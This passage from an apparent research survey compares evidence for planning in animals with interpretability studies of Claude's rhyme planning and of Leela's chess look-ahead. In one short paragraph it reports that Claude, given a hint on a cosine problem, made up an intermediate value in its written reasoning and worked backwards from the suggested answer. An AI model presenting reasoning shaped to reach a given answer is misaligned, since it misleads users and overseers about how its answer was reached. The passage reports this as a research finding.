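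Learned patterns are less likely to be enough when a problem is unfamiliar. Guez and colleagues trained their agent on Sokoban levels with four boxes and then tested it on levels with up to seven. Its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version. An earlier agent, which was designed to simulate the results of its actions, lost 34%. So the agent with built-in simulation did worse on this test of planning than the one without it. The test measures how well an agent copes with harder puzzles, which depends only partly on how it chooses its moves.

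Changing the rules should be an especially good test of planning, because a planner that understood the new rules could work out their consequences, while a system relying on old habits would be misled. But *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested language models on reasoning in imaginary worlds where familiar facts don't hold, and found that they seemed to be distracted by what they had learned about the real world. A model might therefore be able to look ahead and still fail because it keeps returning to the old facts. Ruoss and colleagues' network can't be tested this way, because its input describes only a chess position and a possible move, with no place for a new rule.

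Two explanations are therefore tied only on the tests that researchers have run so far. A conversation longer than an hour would expose Block's machine, although a longer tape would restore the tie. Similarly, defenders of a non-planning explanation can often account for a new result by supposing that the network has learned one more pattern. Each addition makes their explanation less plausible, particularly if the network succeeds on problems unlike any in its training. Researchers who study animals have long designed each new experiment to test the simplest explanation that survived the last one.

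## How has the same question been handled for animals?

Researchers have argued for about twenty years over whether birds and apes plan for the future or only behave as if they did. Neuroscientists have also recorded activity in rats' brains that seems to represent paths the rats haven't yet taken.

### Jays, apes and ravens

Western scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. In 2007, Raby and colleagues tested whether eight of them could provide for a morning without breakfast. According to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, the birds learned that they would get breakfast if they woke up in one room but not in another. During this period they had only powdered food, which they couldn't hide, so they had no chance to learn that hiding food helped. Then, on a single evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole pieces of food that they could hide. The jays hid an average of about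 16.3 pieces in the room without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other.

Foresight would explain this result, but so would a disposition to store food wherever a jay has gone hungry. Jays specialize in storing food, so they might have such a disposition, and it would not require them to represent the next morning.

Apes don't store food in this way, so Mulcahy and Call's experiment with orangutans and bonobos (2006) avoids this objection. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes the design. The apes first learned to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. Mulcahy and Call then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the tool and three useless objects. They took the ape to a waiting room, cleared away whatever it had left behind, and let it return after an hour, or after 14 hours in one experiment. An ape that had taken the tool and brought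 it back could then get the reward. Mulcahy and Call concluded that this was a genuine case of planning.

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, gave similar problems to five ravens. Ravens store food, but they don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. The birds learned to open a box by dropping in a stone, and to exchange a token for food with a human. Later they chose from a tray that held the stone or token and three useless objects, at least 15 minutes before they could use what they took. They chose the stone in 50 of 56 trials and the token in 143 of 144. They also did well when they had to wait 17 hours.

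Kabadayi and Osvath had two main reasons for thinking the ravens were planning. First, every bird chose correctly on its first trial, before it could have formed a habit of choosing that object from the tray. Second, when a small piece of food was added to the tray, the birds' choices depended on how long they had to wait to use the stone or token. They passed up the food and took the useful object every time when they could use it straight away, but only about 73% of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes. Kabadayi and Osvath argued that the delay would have made no difference if the birds had simply come to value the object for itself.

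### A learner that looks like a planner

Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf replied that the ravens may have succeeded through associative learning, in which an animal learns from experience which things and actions go with reward. Lind tested this by giving a simulated learner the same training and choices as the apes and ravens.

The learner stores two kinds of number. For each thing it might see, S, and each action it might take, B, it stores v(S, B), the value of taking that action. It also stores w(S), the value of the thing itself. Suppose that it sees S, does B and then meets something new, S′. If u(S′) is the inborn value of S′, which is high for food and zero for a stone, the learner updates its numbers as follows:

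- new v(S, B) = v(S, B) + α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]
- new w(S) = w(S) + α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here α is the speed of learning, which Lind set at 0.2. He gave the best food a value of 6 and started every v at 1. We assume every w starts at 0 and ignore the small penalty that Lind attached to each action.

A simulated raven picks up the stone, comes to the box, drops the stone in and gets the food. On the first trial, picking up the stone leads only to the box, which has no value yet, so the value of picking it up falls from 1 to 0.8. But the box leads to food, so its value rises from 0 to 1.2. On the second trial, picking up the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so the value of picking it up rises to 0.88. The value of the box rises again, to 2.16, and on the third trial the value of picking up the stone reaches about 1.14. With enough training, that value approaches 6.

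At the tray, the learner tends to pick the object with the highest stored value. This is usually the stone, because training has raised its value and lowered that of the useless objects. Like the habit learner in the maze, it relies only on stored values, and the stone's value doesn't represent the fact that a box will appear in 15 minutes.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study, and they reproduced the main patterns. They did well at the start of testing because of their training, which explains the ravens' success on their first trials. They preferred the stone to the small piece of food, which had a value of only 2 in the simulation. The simulated animals also did better when they could use the object immediately, because a correct choice was then rewarded every time. Kabadayi and Osvath's test of the delay therefore doesn't rule out associative learning. The real ravens had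 also had more practice by that test, which came last.

A simpler learner without w failed. Picking up a stone never leads directly to food, so the learner never learned to value the stone and increasingly took the small piece of food instead. Lind complains that researchers often rule out only this simplest kind of association and then conclude that the animal must be planning.

Lind's simulation fits least well with one of Mulcahy and Call's controls, in which new apes got a reward for bringing back the tool but didn't have to use it. If apes just learn that carrying the tool leads to a reward, they should have learned it here too, but they brought back the correct tool in only 2 of 16 trials. The simulated apes did better. Lind replies that the connection between tool and reward was less clear in this control, which would also make it harder to learn by association. This is plausible.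 The control still gives some support to planning, but 16 trials are very few.

Lind concludes only that we can't rule out associative learning, so the experiments don't decide between it and planning. Some researchers on the other side of the debate have acknowledged the same about their own work. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a 2013 study of bartering, acknowledges that the apes may have chosen the right object because training had so often paired it with reward. Lind's result also doesn't show that association explains all clever animal behavior. According to *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a 2020 review, chicks with no relevant experience will move away from something they want to get around a barrier.

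The two sides also disagree about what planning is. In their reply to Redshaw and colleagues, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no predisposition. Lind says his learner meets this definition, even though it can't mentally simulate different outcomes. If he is right, meeting the definition isn't enough for foresight, because the learner doesn't represent the outcome.

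A better experiment could still distinguish between the competing explanations. Lind recommends testing animals without rewarding them during the test, as researchers do in devaluation experiments with rats. Mulcahy and Call, like Kabadayi and Osvath, rewarded most correct choices throughout.

### Paths in the rat's brain

The hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Researchers can record many of these cells as a rat moves around and learn to read its position from their activity. Sometimes the cells fire in a sequence that corresponds to a path away from where the rat is. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from rats in a maze with a choice between two paths. At the decision point, the decoded position ran ahead of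 the rat, first down one path and then down the other.

As with a probe, decoding the two paths doesn't show that the rat used them to choose. If the rat did compare them as options, that would be search.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for a closer connection between place cell activity and what the rat did next. They recorded up to 250 cells at a time in each of four rats, in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. The rats alternated between searching for chocolate in an unknown well and returning to a "home" well that changed each day. While a rat paused away from home, its place cells often fired in bursts of about a tenth of a second that traced a path across the arena. These paths ended at the home well more often than at any other, and they matched the route the rat was about to take better than the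 one it had just taken.

For the first 19 trials of each day, the rat started each journey home from a different well, so it had to find a new route every time. The sequences still matched the route it was about to take. They also matched when the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, and they represented the home well less than they did before journeys home. Pfeiffer and Foster therefore suggested that the sequences were part of a flexible planning mechanism rather than just a replay of earlier journeys.

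### Plans or memories?

*Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) describes a task designed to separate where a rat was going from where it had often found food. Four rats chose between eight arms of a maze. Only one arm provided food at a time, and after 4 to 15 visits the food moved to another arm without warning. Before each choice, the rat had to wait at a port in the middle of the maze, which gave it time to plan.

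During these waits, the rats most often replayed the arm where the food used to be. While a rat was searching for the new location, about 20% of its arm replays were of the old one, compared with 12.5% if it had replayed all eight arms equally. The rats replayed the arm they were about to choose only slightly more often than chance, and some rats didn't show even that difference. The same pattern held once the rats were returning reliably to the food's new location. They replayed that location more only after they had been rewarded there several times.

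A plan wouldn't have to match a rat's next choice, because the rat might replay an arm of the maze in order to reject it. Gillespie and colleagues found that a rat was no more or less likely to visit the old location after replaying it. The rats also replayed the correct arm no less often before they made a mistake. The researchers concluded that replay helps to preserve memories of places that have been rewarding or that the rat hasn't visited lately.

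Gillespie and colleagues' explanation could also account for much of what Pfeiffer and Foster found. Their rats might have replayed paths to the home well because they had found chocolate there many times. If rats also avoid replaying the path they have just taken, the sequences will match the future path better than the past one. It's less clear that this explains why the sequences matched the future path when the rat was about to go somewhere other than home.

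Hippocampal activity that represents a route a rat has never travelled need not be a plan. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, Diekmann and colleagues (2023) propose a simple rule that selects experiences by their strength and similarity, and avoids repeating those it has just selected. This rule can produce new sequences without being directed towards a goal. Recordings from inside the brain, like behaviour, can therefore fit both planning and a simpler explanation.

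Later research suggests that whether this activity reflects planning may depend on when it occurs. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they replayed paths they had taken less often recently, which looks more like preserving memories. Gillespie and colleagues also leave open the possibility that rats plan using other sequences, which occur while they are moving. *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2015) found that how far ahead these sequences reached varied with the rat's goal. However, *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) found no such sequences directed at the goal.

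### Interrupting the sequences

These recordings can't show that the animal uses the sequences. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues tested this in *Awake hippocampal sharp-wave ripples support spatial memory* (2012) by interrupting ripples in awake rats that were learning to alternate between places in a maze. Ripples are brief bursts of fast electrical activity during which replay usually occurs. The rats learned less well and performed worse throughout training. Their place cells still fired in the right places, so the interruption hadn't simply destroyed their map of the maze.

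Interrupting the ripples provides stronger evidence than matching a sequence to a route, because it shows that something in the ripples contributes to behaviour. But the interruption stops the whole ripple, whichever path it represents. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the rats may have done worse because they couldn't update memories they would later have used for planning. To show that a particular sequence was a plan, researchers would need to change the path it represented and see whether the rat changed its route to match.

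Later experiments also make it harder to generalise from Jadhav and colleagues' result. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and colleagues (2024) interrupted ripples in tasks where rats repeatedly had to learn new locations, and the rats remembered them just as well. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals could take new routes to a familiar goal even when the hippocampus wasn't working. The goal in Pfeiffer and Foster's task moved every day, so that task may have depended more on the hippocampus. Still, a rat's ability to find a new route doesn't show that it used the sequences in its hippocampus to plan it.

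These researchers all treat brain activity as relevant to whether an animal plans, but they dispute what the activity represents and whether the animal uses it. Similar disputes arise over artificial networks. Researchers learn what a place cell represents while the rat is running, then assume that it represents the same place when the rat is standing still. They make a similar assumption when they interpret a "rabbit" feature that is active before the model writes the word.

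Networks are much easier to examine than animals' brains. Pfeiffer and Foster could record only a small fraction of the cells in a rat's hippocampus, and they couldn't put the rat back in exactly the same state to see what it would have done if one sequence had been different. Researchers with access to a network can record every activation, then run the same input again and change only the activation they are interested in. But it can be harder to work out what a network might have learned by association than what an animal might have. Lind could list the ravens' experience with the token, including 35 training trials, but a language model has learned from far more text than anyone could read.

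## What did researchers find inside a language model that writes rhymes?

Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku had improvised the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If it had, two paths through the network would have met only at the end of the line, one favouring words that made sense after "starving" and the other favouring words that rhymed with "grab it". The model would have chosen "rabbit" because both paths favoured it. The network would not have needed to represent "rabbit" any earlier, and the choice of the preceding words would not have depended on it.

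### Tracing a word back to its causes

To find out which paths the model used, the researchers needed components they could interpret, so they built a replacement model in which the 30 million features described earlier replace the neurons in some of the original's layers. Only a small number of these features are active at once.

The replacement model is an imperfect copy. For each text they study, Lindsey and colleagues measure the gap between its activations and the original's, and add the difference back in as "error nodes". Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of the computation the features miss. The replacement model also does not imitate the attention layers, and copies their attention patterns from the original. The method can therefore show that information from the line break reached the last word, but not why the model attended to the line break.

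The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which maps the features that contributed to an output and how they influenced one another. They start from the output, here the word "rabbit", and work backwards to the features that made it more likely, then to the features that activated those, continuing until they reach the words of the prompt. They drop whatever contributed little and manually group features with related meanings.

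An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only a hypothesis about the original. To test the hypothesis, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model by holding the group at a negative multiple of its normal value, or activate features they found in another text, and then see what the model writes. They choose the labels and groups before they see the results, so they can't adjust them to fit.

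A feature's label can be misleading on its own. In the rabbit couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found one feature that typically becomes active just before the word "rabbit" but makes the model less likely to produce it. They suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

### Two candidates at the line break

The graph for "rabbit" did not show two paths meeting at the end of the line. An important part of it was at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In outline, the steps were:

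1. Features active at the word "it" in "grab it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The rhyme features activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These were active at the line break.
3. When the model reached the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features from the line break activated other features that promote writing "rabbit".

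The candidate word "habit" rhymes with "rabbit" but has nothing to do with carrots, so the model probably didn't activate it just because of the subject of the first line.

These features could be active at the line break even if the model were improvising and made no use of them, so the researchers intervened on the original model at that point. In their first tests, they kept the second line unchanged up to its last word and measured how likely the model was to choose different last words. Suppressing the features for the candidate words or the rhyme, or adding different ones, strongly affected those probabilities.

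The result for the rhyme features is weak evidence against improvisation, because a model that improvises must also represent the sound it has to match. The result for "rabbit" itself is stronger evidence, because a model that chose the word only at the end of the line would not need to represent it six words earlier.

In another test, the researchers varied where they intervened. At one position after another, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. This helps rule out the simple explanation that the feature makes the model more likely to write "green" wherever it is active. If it did, adding it just before the last word should have worked at least as well, but it had no effect there. The model seems to treat a word represented at the line break as the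 ending for the next line.

The line break may be a natural place to store such information. In several of their other case studies, Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the model stored important information at line breaks and punctuation marks. For example, features that represent a request as harmful are often active at the line breaks that follow it.

These findings all concern forward planning, and the evidence for it in this couplet is good. The features were active before the line began, they contributed to the line's last word in the replacement model, and changing them in the original model changed that word.

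### The words before the rhyme

The model could plan forward even if it wrote "His hunger was like a starving" without regard to how the line would end. To test for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, starting from the word "like".

The "rabbit" features at the line break appeared in this graph too. They promoted a group of features usually active before comparisons, in phrases such as "like a". The line is about a man's hunger, so a comparison is a natural way to end it with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced this transition with one that suited "habit".

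The researchers then repeated their interventions and let the model write the whole line again, taking 500 samples per intervention to estimate how often it chose different endings. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a new line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed, though Anthropic describes the line as sensible.

These results are harder to reconcile with improvisation than the earlier ones, because they show a representation of the last word affecting the words before it. But "rabbit" might have influenced the line as its topic rather than as its planned last word. Reading about a carrot might activate the model's representation of rabbits, and a line influenced by that representation might well mention one. Suppressing it would then change the middle of the line even if the model had never planned a particular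 last word.

A larger test helps separate these explanations. Lindsey and colleagues added the features for "rabbit" and "green" at the planning stage in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. If the features only set a topic, the word could appear anywhere in the line or not at all, so it would be surprising for it to come last so often.

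The published examples show how the model got there:

| First line | Original last word | With "rabbit" added | With "green" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The silver moon casts its gentle light" | "night" | "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" | "Upon the meadow's verdant green" |
| "Boxes of books, a reader's delight" | "might" | "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit" | "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green" |
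| "There once was a bot named Claude" | "flawed" | "Who loved to chat like a rabbit" | "Who tried to be helpful and green" |

Some of these lines clearly prepare for their endings. The moonlight falls on a meadow, which gives the model something to call green, and the pages "hop and bounce" before the rabbit appears. Others do this much less well. "Who tried to be helpful and" could lead to almost any adjective, and "green" seems tacked on. The 70% figure counts only how often the model reached the added ending, so it doesn't measure how often the model chose the earlier words to suit that ending. The evidence for backward planning comes from the graph for "like", the related interventions and individual lines such as the one about the meadow.

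One published line also suggests that topic played some part. With the "rabbit" feature added, the model followed "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall" with "Soft and slow like a timid hare". Lindsey and colleagues list this among their successes, although the line ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit". The feature may represent the animal as well as the word, in which case the model could be choosing a meaning first and a word for it later. That would still be a kind of planning, but less exact than settling on a rhyme.

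Adding "green" also partly tests the standard proposed earlier, that backward planning should still work when the goal changes. The model had probably not learned a ready-made way to get from a silver moon to "green", yet it produced a reasonable one. Anthropic sees this kind of result as a sign of "adaptive flexibility". But the researchers changed the goal by altering the model's activations, which may not be the same as the model changing its goal without intervention.

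### Did the model compare its options?

Lindsey and colleagues think it is important that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. They say the model was "considering multiple alternatives" rather than simply predicting its own output, and that pushing it towards either word changed what it wrote.

The experiments don't show the model comparing two possible lines and choosing the better one, which would be a form of search. Two candidates can be active together, and the stronger can win, without the model working out what either line would be like. Bush and colleagues would require the model to evaluate its plans, and nothing in the couplet shows that it did. The lines ending in "green" suggest that it sometimes didn't, since the model wrote towards "green" even though it spoiled the rhyme. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers may have made the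 added feature strong enough to override any check the model would normally carry out.

The model seems to have a separate feature for each possible ending, and it can hold several at once. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that this way of representing alternatives could work for complicated plans. A plan with many parts could hardly have its own feature ready in advance, so the model would presumably have to combine features. The researchers leave open how it might do that.

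The researchers found one other case of the model working backwards. They gave it a mathematics problem it couldn't easily solve, involving the cosine of a large number, and a hint about the answer. In its written reasoning, the model made up an intermediate value that would lead to the suggested answer, and the researchers could see inside the model that it had worked back from the answer to that value. This shows that backward planning isn't limited to poems, although the user supplied the goal in this case, whereas the model had to come up with "rabbit" itself in the couplet.

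### How often did it plan?

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the replacement model may lack features for some planned words, or that the language model may not always plan.

If the first explanation is correct, the model might plan nearly every rhyme. If the second is, it may improvise about half the time, and the rabbit couplet would show only one of its two ways of writing verse. The experiment with 25 poems suggests that the model can usually follow a planned ending when researchers provide one, but it doesn't show how often the model plans an ending itself, so both explanations remain possible.

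The couplet therefore shows that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is. Collecting more cases this way is slow. According to Anthropic, in 2025 it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, and the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Planned words in later models

Anthropic's researchers have since used two methods to look for planned rhymes in newer Claude models. Outsiders can't examine these models in the same way, so independent tests have to use open models, whose internals anyone can study.

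*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns activations into ordinary English. One network writes a paragraph about an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the paragraph alone. Training rewards both networks for accurate reconstruction, so the paragraph should contain much of the information in the activation. Anthropic reports that when the researchers used this method on the rabbit couplet, the descriptions showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end the line with "rabbit".

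This result adds less than it might seem to. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that these descriptions can contain false claims. If the activation at the line break carries information about a carrot and the sound of "grab it", the first network might guess "rabbit" from those clues, as a human reader might. However, editing the descriptions has changed what models write in some examples, which helps to show that the descriptions can capture something the model uses. Anthropic had also already published this couplet in March 2025, so a newer model might have read it during training and remembered how it ends.

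Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a new couplet and also intervened on the plan. Their method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't require a replacement model. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over a thousand texts, so the direction reflects the model's general tendency to produce the word rather than the word's role in one sentence. At any point in a text, they can then list the words the model is most disposed to produce.

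The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". They then swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", and the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The new ending still rhymed with "night", unlike "green" in the earlier study, and the word before it changed to fit.

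This is further evidence of backward planning, in a newer model and with a different method, but it is narrower than the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that "the whole line changes", but in the technical paper's example, "coming fight" changes to "morning light". The researchers also made the exchange at every position in the text, not just at the start of the line, so the representation that led to "morning" may have been active immediately before that word. The planned rhyme would then have influenced only the word before it, as when someone says "an" because "accountant" is coming next.

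Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much the model depends on representations of this kind. At each position they removed the ten most active ones, except any that stood for a word the model was about to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, unaltered model. Losing planned rhymes should make sonnets worse, but the intervention also damaged the model's translations and summaries, so the decline may have had more to do with losing track of meaning.

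## What did researchers find inside a chess network?

Planning is easier to study in chess than in poetry, where nobody can say in advance which word a language model should plan for when it begins a couplet. Many chess positions have a single best line of play, so researchers know which future moves a network should represent if it looks ahead, and on which squares those moves take place. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied such positions in Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program usually called Leela.

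### How the network chooses a move

The full program combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, without the search. This network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move. A slightly smaller version, also playing without search, reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, far above most amateurs.

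The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers. Leela has a set of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each token. Attention can move information between any two squares. The network finally scores each move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. It does all this in one pass, then starts afresh on the next position.

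Leela carries nothing over from one move to the next, which limits what a plan could do. If it represents a rook move two turns ahead, that representation can't directly cause the rook move when the time comes. In Claude's case, the "rabbit" features at the line break were still available when it reached the end of the line. Leela therefore can't plan forward in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, except indirectly, by making a good first move that leaves the board ready for the later one. But it could still choose its present move because of the later one, which matters more for foresight.

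### Puzzles that are hard to solve at a glance

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If Leela looks ahead, something about the rook move should influence its choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They used a much smaller and weaker network to filter out puzzles that simple rules of thumb could solve. They kept a puzzle only if the weaker network assigned no more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves, while Leela assigned at least 50% to each. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy even for the weaker network to predict, so that there would be only one third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

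Activation patching also needs a second position to take activations from. If the researchers had added an enemy pawn that could capture a piece on the winning square, patching might only have disrupted a basic check for whether the square was safe. So they generated hundreds of small changes to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept the changes that made Leela give the winning move a probability below 10% but barely lowered the probability the weaker network gave it. From these they picked the one that least altered the weaker network's probabilities across all moves.

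This procedure excludes only the rules of thumb that the weaker network had learned. Leela's network has 109 million adjustable numbers and the weaker one has 390,000, so Leela's network could have learned many rules of thumb that the weaker one is too small to hold.

### The square where the later move lands

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original position, replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position, and measured how much the log odds of the winning move fell. If a move has probability p, its log odds are

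ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% corresponds to log odds of 0. Log odds of −1.88 correspond to a probability of about 13%.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the winning first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to about 58%. For comparison, the researchers patched the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which were bound to matter. This reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

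The important square also changed from layer to layer. It was the altered square in early layers, the third move's square in middle layers, and the first move's square in late layers. We would expect this order if the network detects a detail, computes how it affects the rook's move, and uses the result to evaluate the knight's move.

Jenner and colleagues then investigated how information about the later move reaches the present one. The network has 360 attention heads, the components that carry information between squares. One head in layer 12 stood out because it often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. The researchers cut this connection by setting a single number to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections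 together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook, could move between. These heads could help the network work out what a piece would do after landing on its new square. In puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square through the heads for the piece due to land there. The log odds of the winning first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect.

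Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given where the first move landed. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network whose learned numbers had been replaced with random ones. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that Leela uses information about the third move to choose the first.

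The effects were uneven, though. In 83% of the puzzles, the second move lands on the same square as the first, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles. In a podcast interview, *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner also said that some puzzles showed essentially no effect.

The interventions on Leela also gave weaker evidence of planning than those on the couplet. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". Jenner said that he and his colleagues had no comparable result in which they wrote a different future move into Leela's activations and it prepared for that move instead. Removing the direction their probe had found often harmed Leela's play, but so did other changes of similar size. Their experiments show that Leela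 chooses worse moves when information about the third move is damaged, but not that its choice changes to fit a different third move.

### Further ahead, and along more than one line

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for later moves in the same network. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of puzzle, and a probe could read the seventh move slightly better than chance. The count includes the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Cruz thinks the network cannot look much further ahead than that.

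How much a future move mattered depended heavily on the position. Cruz grouped puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. The head Jenner and colleagues singled out was most important when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move landed elsewhere. It did much less in other groups, and in some groups no single head mattered much. Jenner's head was also more important when the line ended in checkmate. So the network seems to have several mechanisms for different kinds of position rather than one general procedure.

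Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play at a time, so their results don't show that Leela searches among several. In the interview, Jenner described two procedures that would fit the evidence. Leela might start from a promising checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might consider several moves it could make now and judge each by what could follow. The first resembles backward planning, and the second comes closer to what Bush and colleagues require, since it evaluates moves by their consequences.

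Cruz tested for search with 609 puzzles that had two good first moves, each with its own follow-up. Leela gave the two moves roughly equal probabilities. Patching the square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. We would expect this if the network looked ahead along both lines and preferred whichever seemed better, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probabilities of all the moves have to add up to 100%. Anything that lowers the probability of one favoured move will tend to raise the probability of the other, even if the network never compares them before its final step.

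Jenner mentioned an informal test that bears on the same question. In puzzles with two ways to start a checkmate, interfering with one left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, but interfering with both lowered it. A system would behave this way if it understood that either checkmate was enough. But he and his colleagues tried this on only a few puzzles and didn't publish it.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the features that contributed to each of the two most probable moves in a newer version of Leela. On average, the two sets overlapped by only about 7%, so the network seems to assess rival moves largely in parallel. This may partly reflect its design, because it scores each move using the pair of squares the piece moves between. The network could also assess moves separately without looking ahead.

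There is some evidence that Leela searches in the limited sense of looking ahead along two lines and choosing the one with the higher score. No one has yet found evidence that it does anything like the search in an ordinary chess engine, which works through a branching tree of moves and replies and updates its evaluation of a move as it goes.

### Could pattern recognition be enough?

Some readers doubt that these experiments show look-ahead along even one line. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a different interpretation of Jenner and colleagues' results. Its test for reasoning in chess is what players call calculation, which means playing out moves in the mind and evaluating the resulting position.

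The puzzle with the knight and rook illustrates the sceptical case. An experienced player might recognise the sacrifice on g6, followed by a rook moving to the king's side, as a familiar pattern. Leela could have learned many such patterns in training. If h4 is part of this pattern, damaging the activations there would stop Leela from recognising it, and the probability of the knight move would fall. The network would only need to register that h4 is important in the present position, without representing the rook as being there later.

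Cruz's findings give some support to the view that Leela is recognising patterns. The head in layer 12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at the start of a line or later, as a pattern detector might. The squares of the opponent's moves also had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles, although a player who calculates a line has to consider the opponent's replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Cruz acknowledges that his results can't settle whether Leela is planning or recognising patterns in a sophisticated way.

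A study of another chess transformer, Maia-3, adds a little more support. Maia-3 imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) found that as the rating went up, the attention heads that mattered for a move tended to lie in deeper layers. The shift was largest for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once. It was about the same size whether a checkmate took one, two or three moves, although we might expect a network that works through a line step by step to need more layers for a longer line. This is only a hint, because Maia-3 is a different network and Litman measured how the computation moves between layers as skill rises, not how many steps it takes.

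The sceptical reading has most trouble explaining the heads that match particular pieces. Suppose a rook will land on h4. No rook is there when Leela chooses its move, yet the choice depends on information passing from h4 through the heads that follow a rook's moves, and hardly at all on the heads for other pieces. The choice seems to depend on what a rook could do from h4, which is a fact about a position that hasn't arisen yet. Pattern recognition can still account for this, but the patterns then have to cover different pieces on different squares, and moves three, five and perhaps seven steps into a line. The more general the patterns become, the more they look like a method for working out where moves lead.

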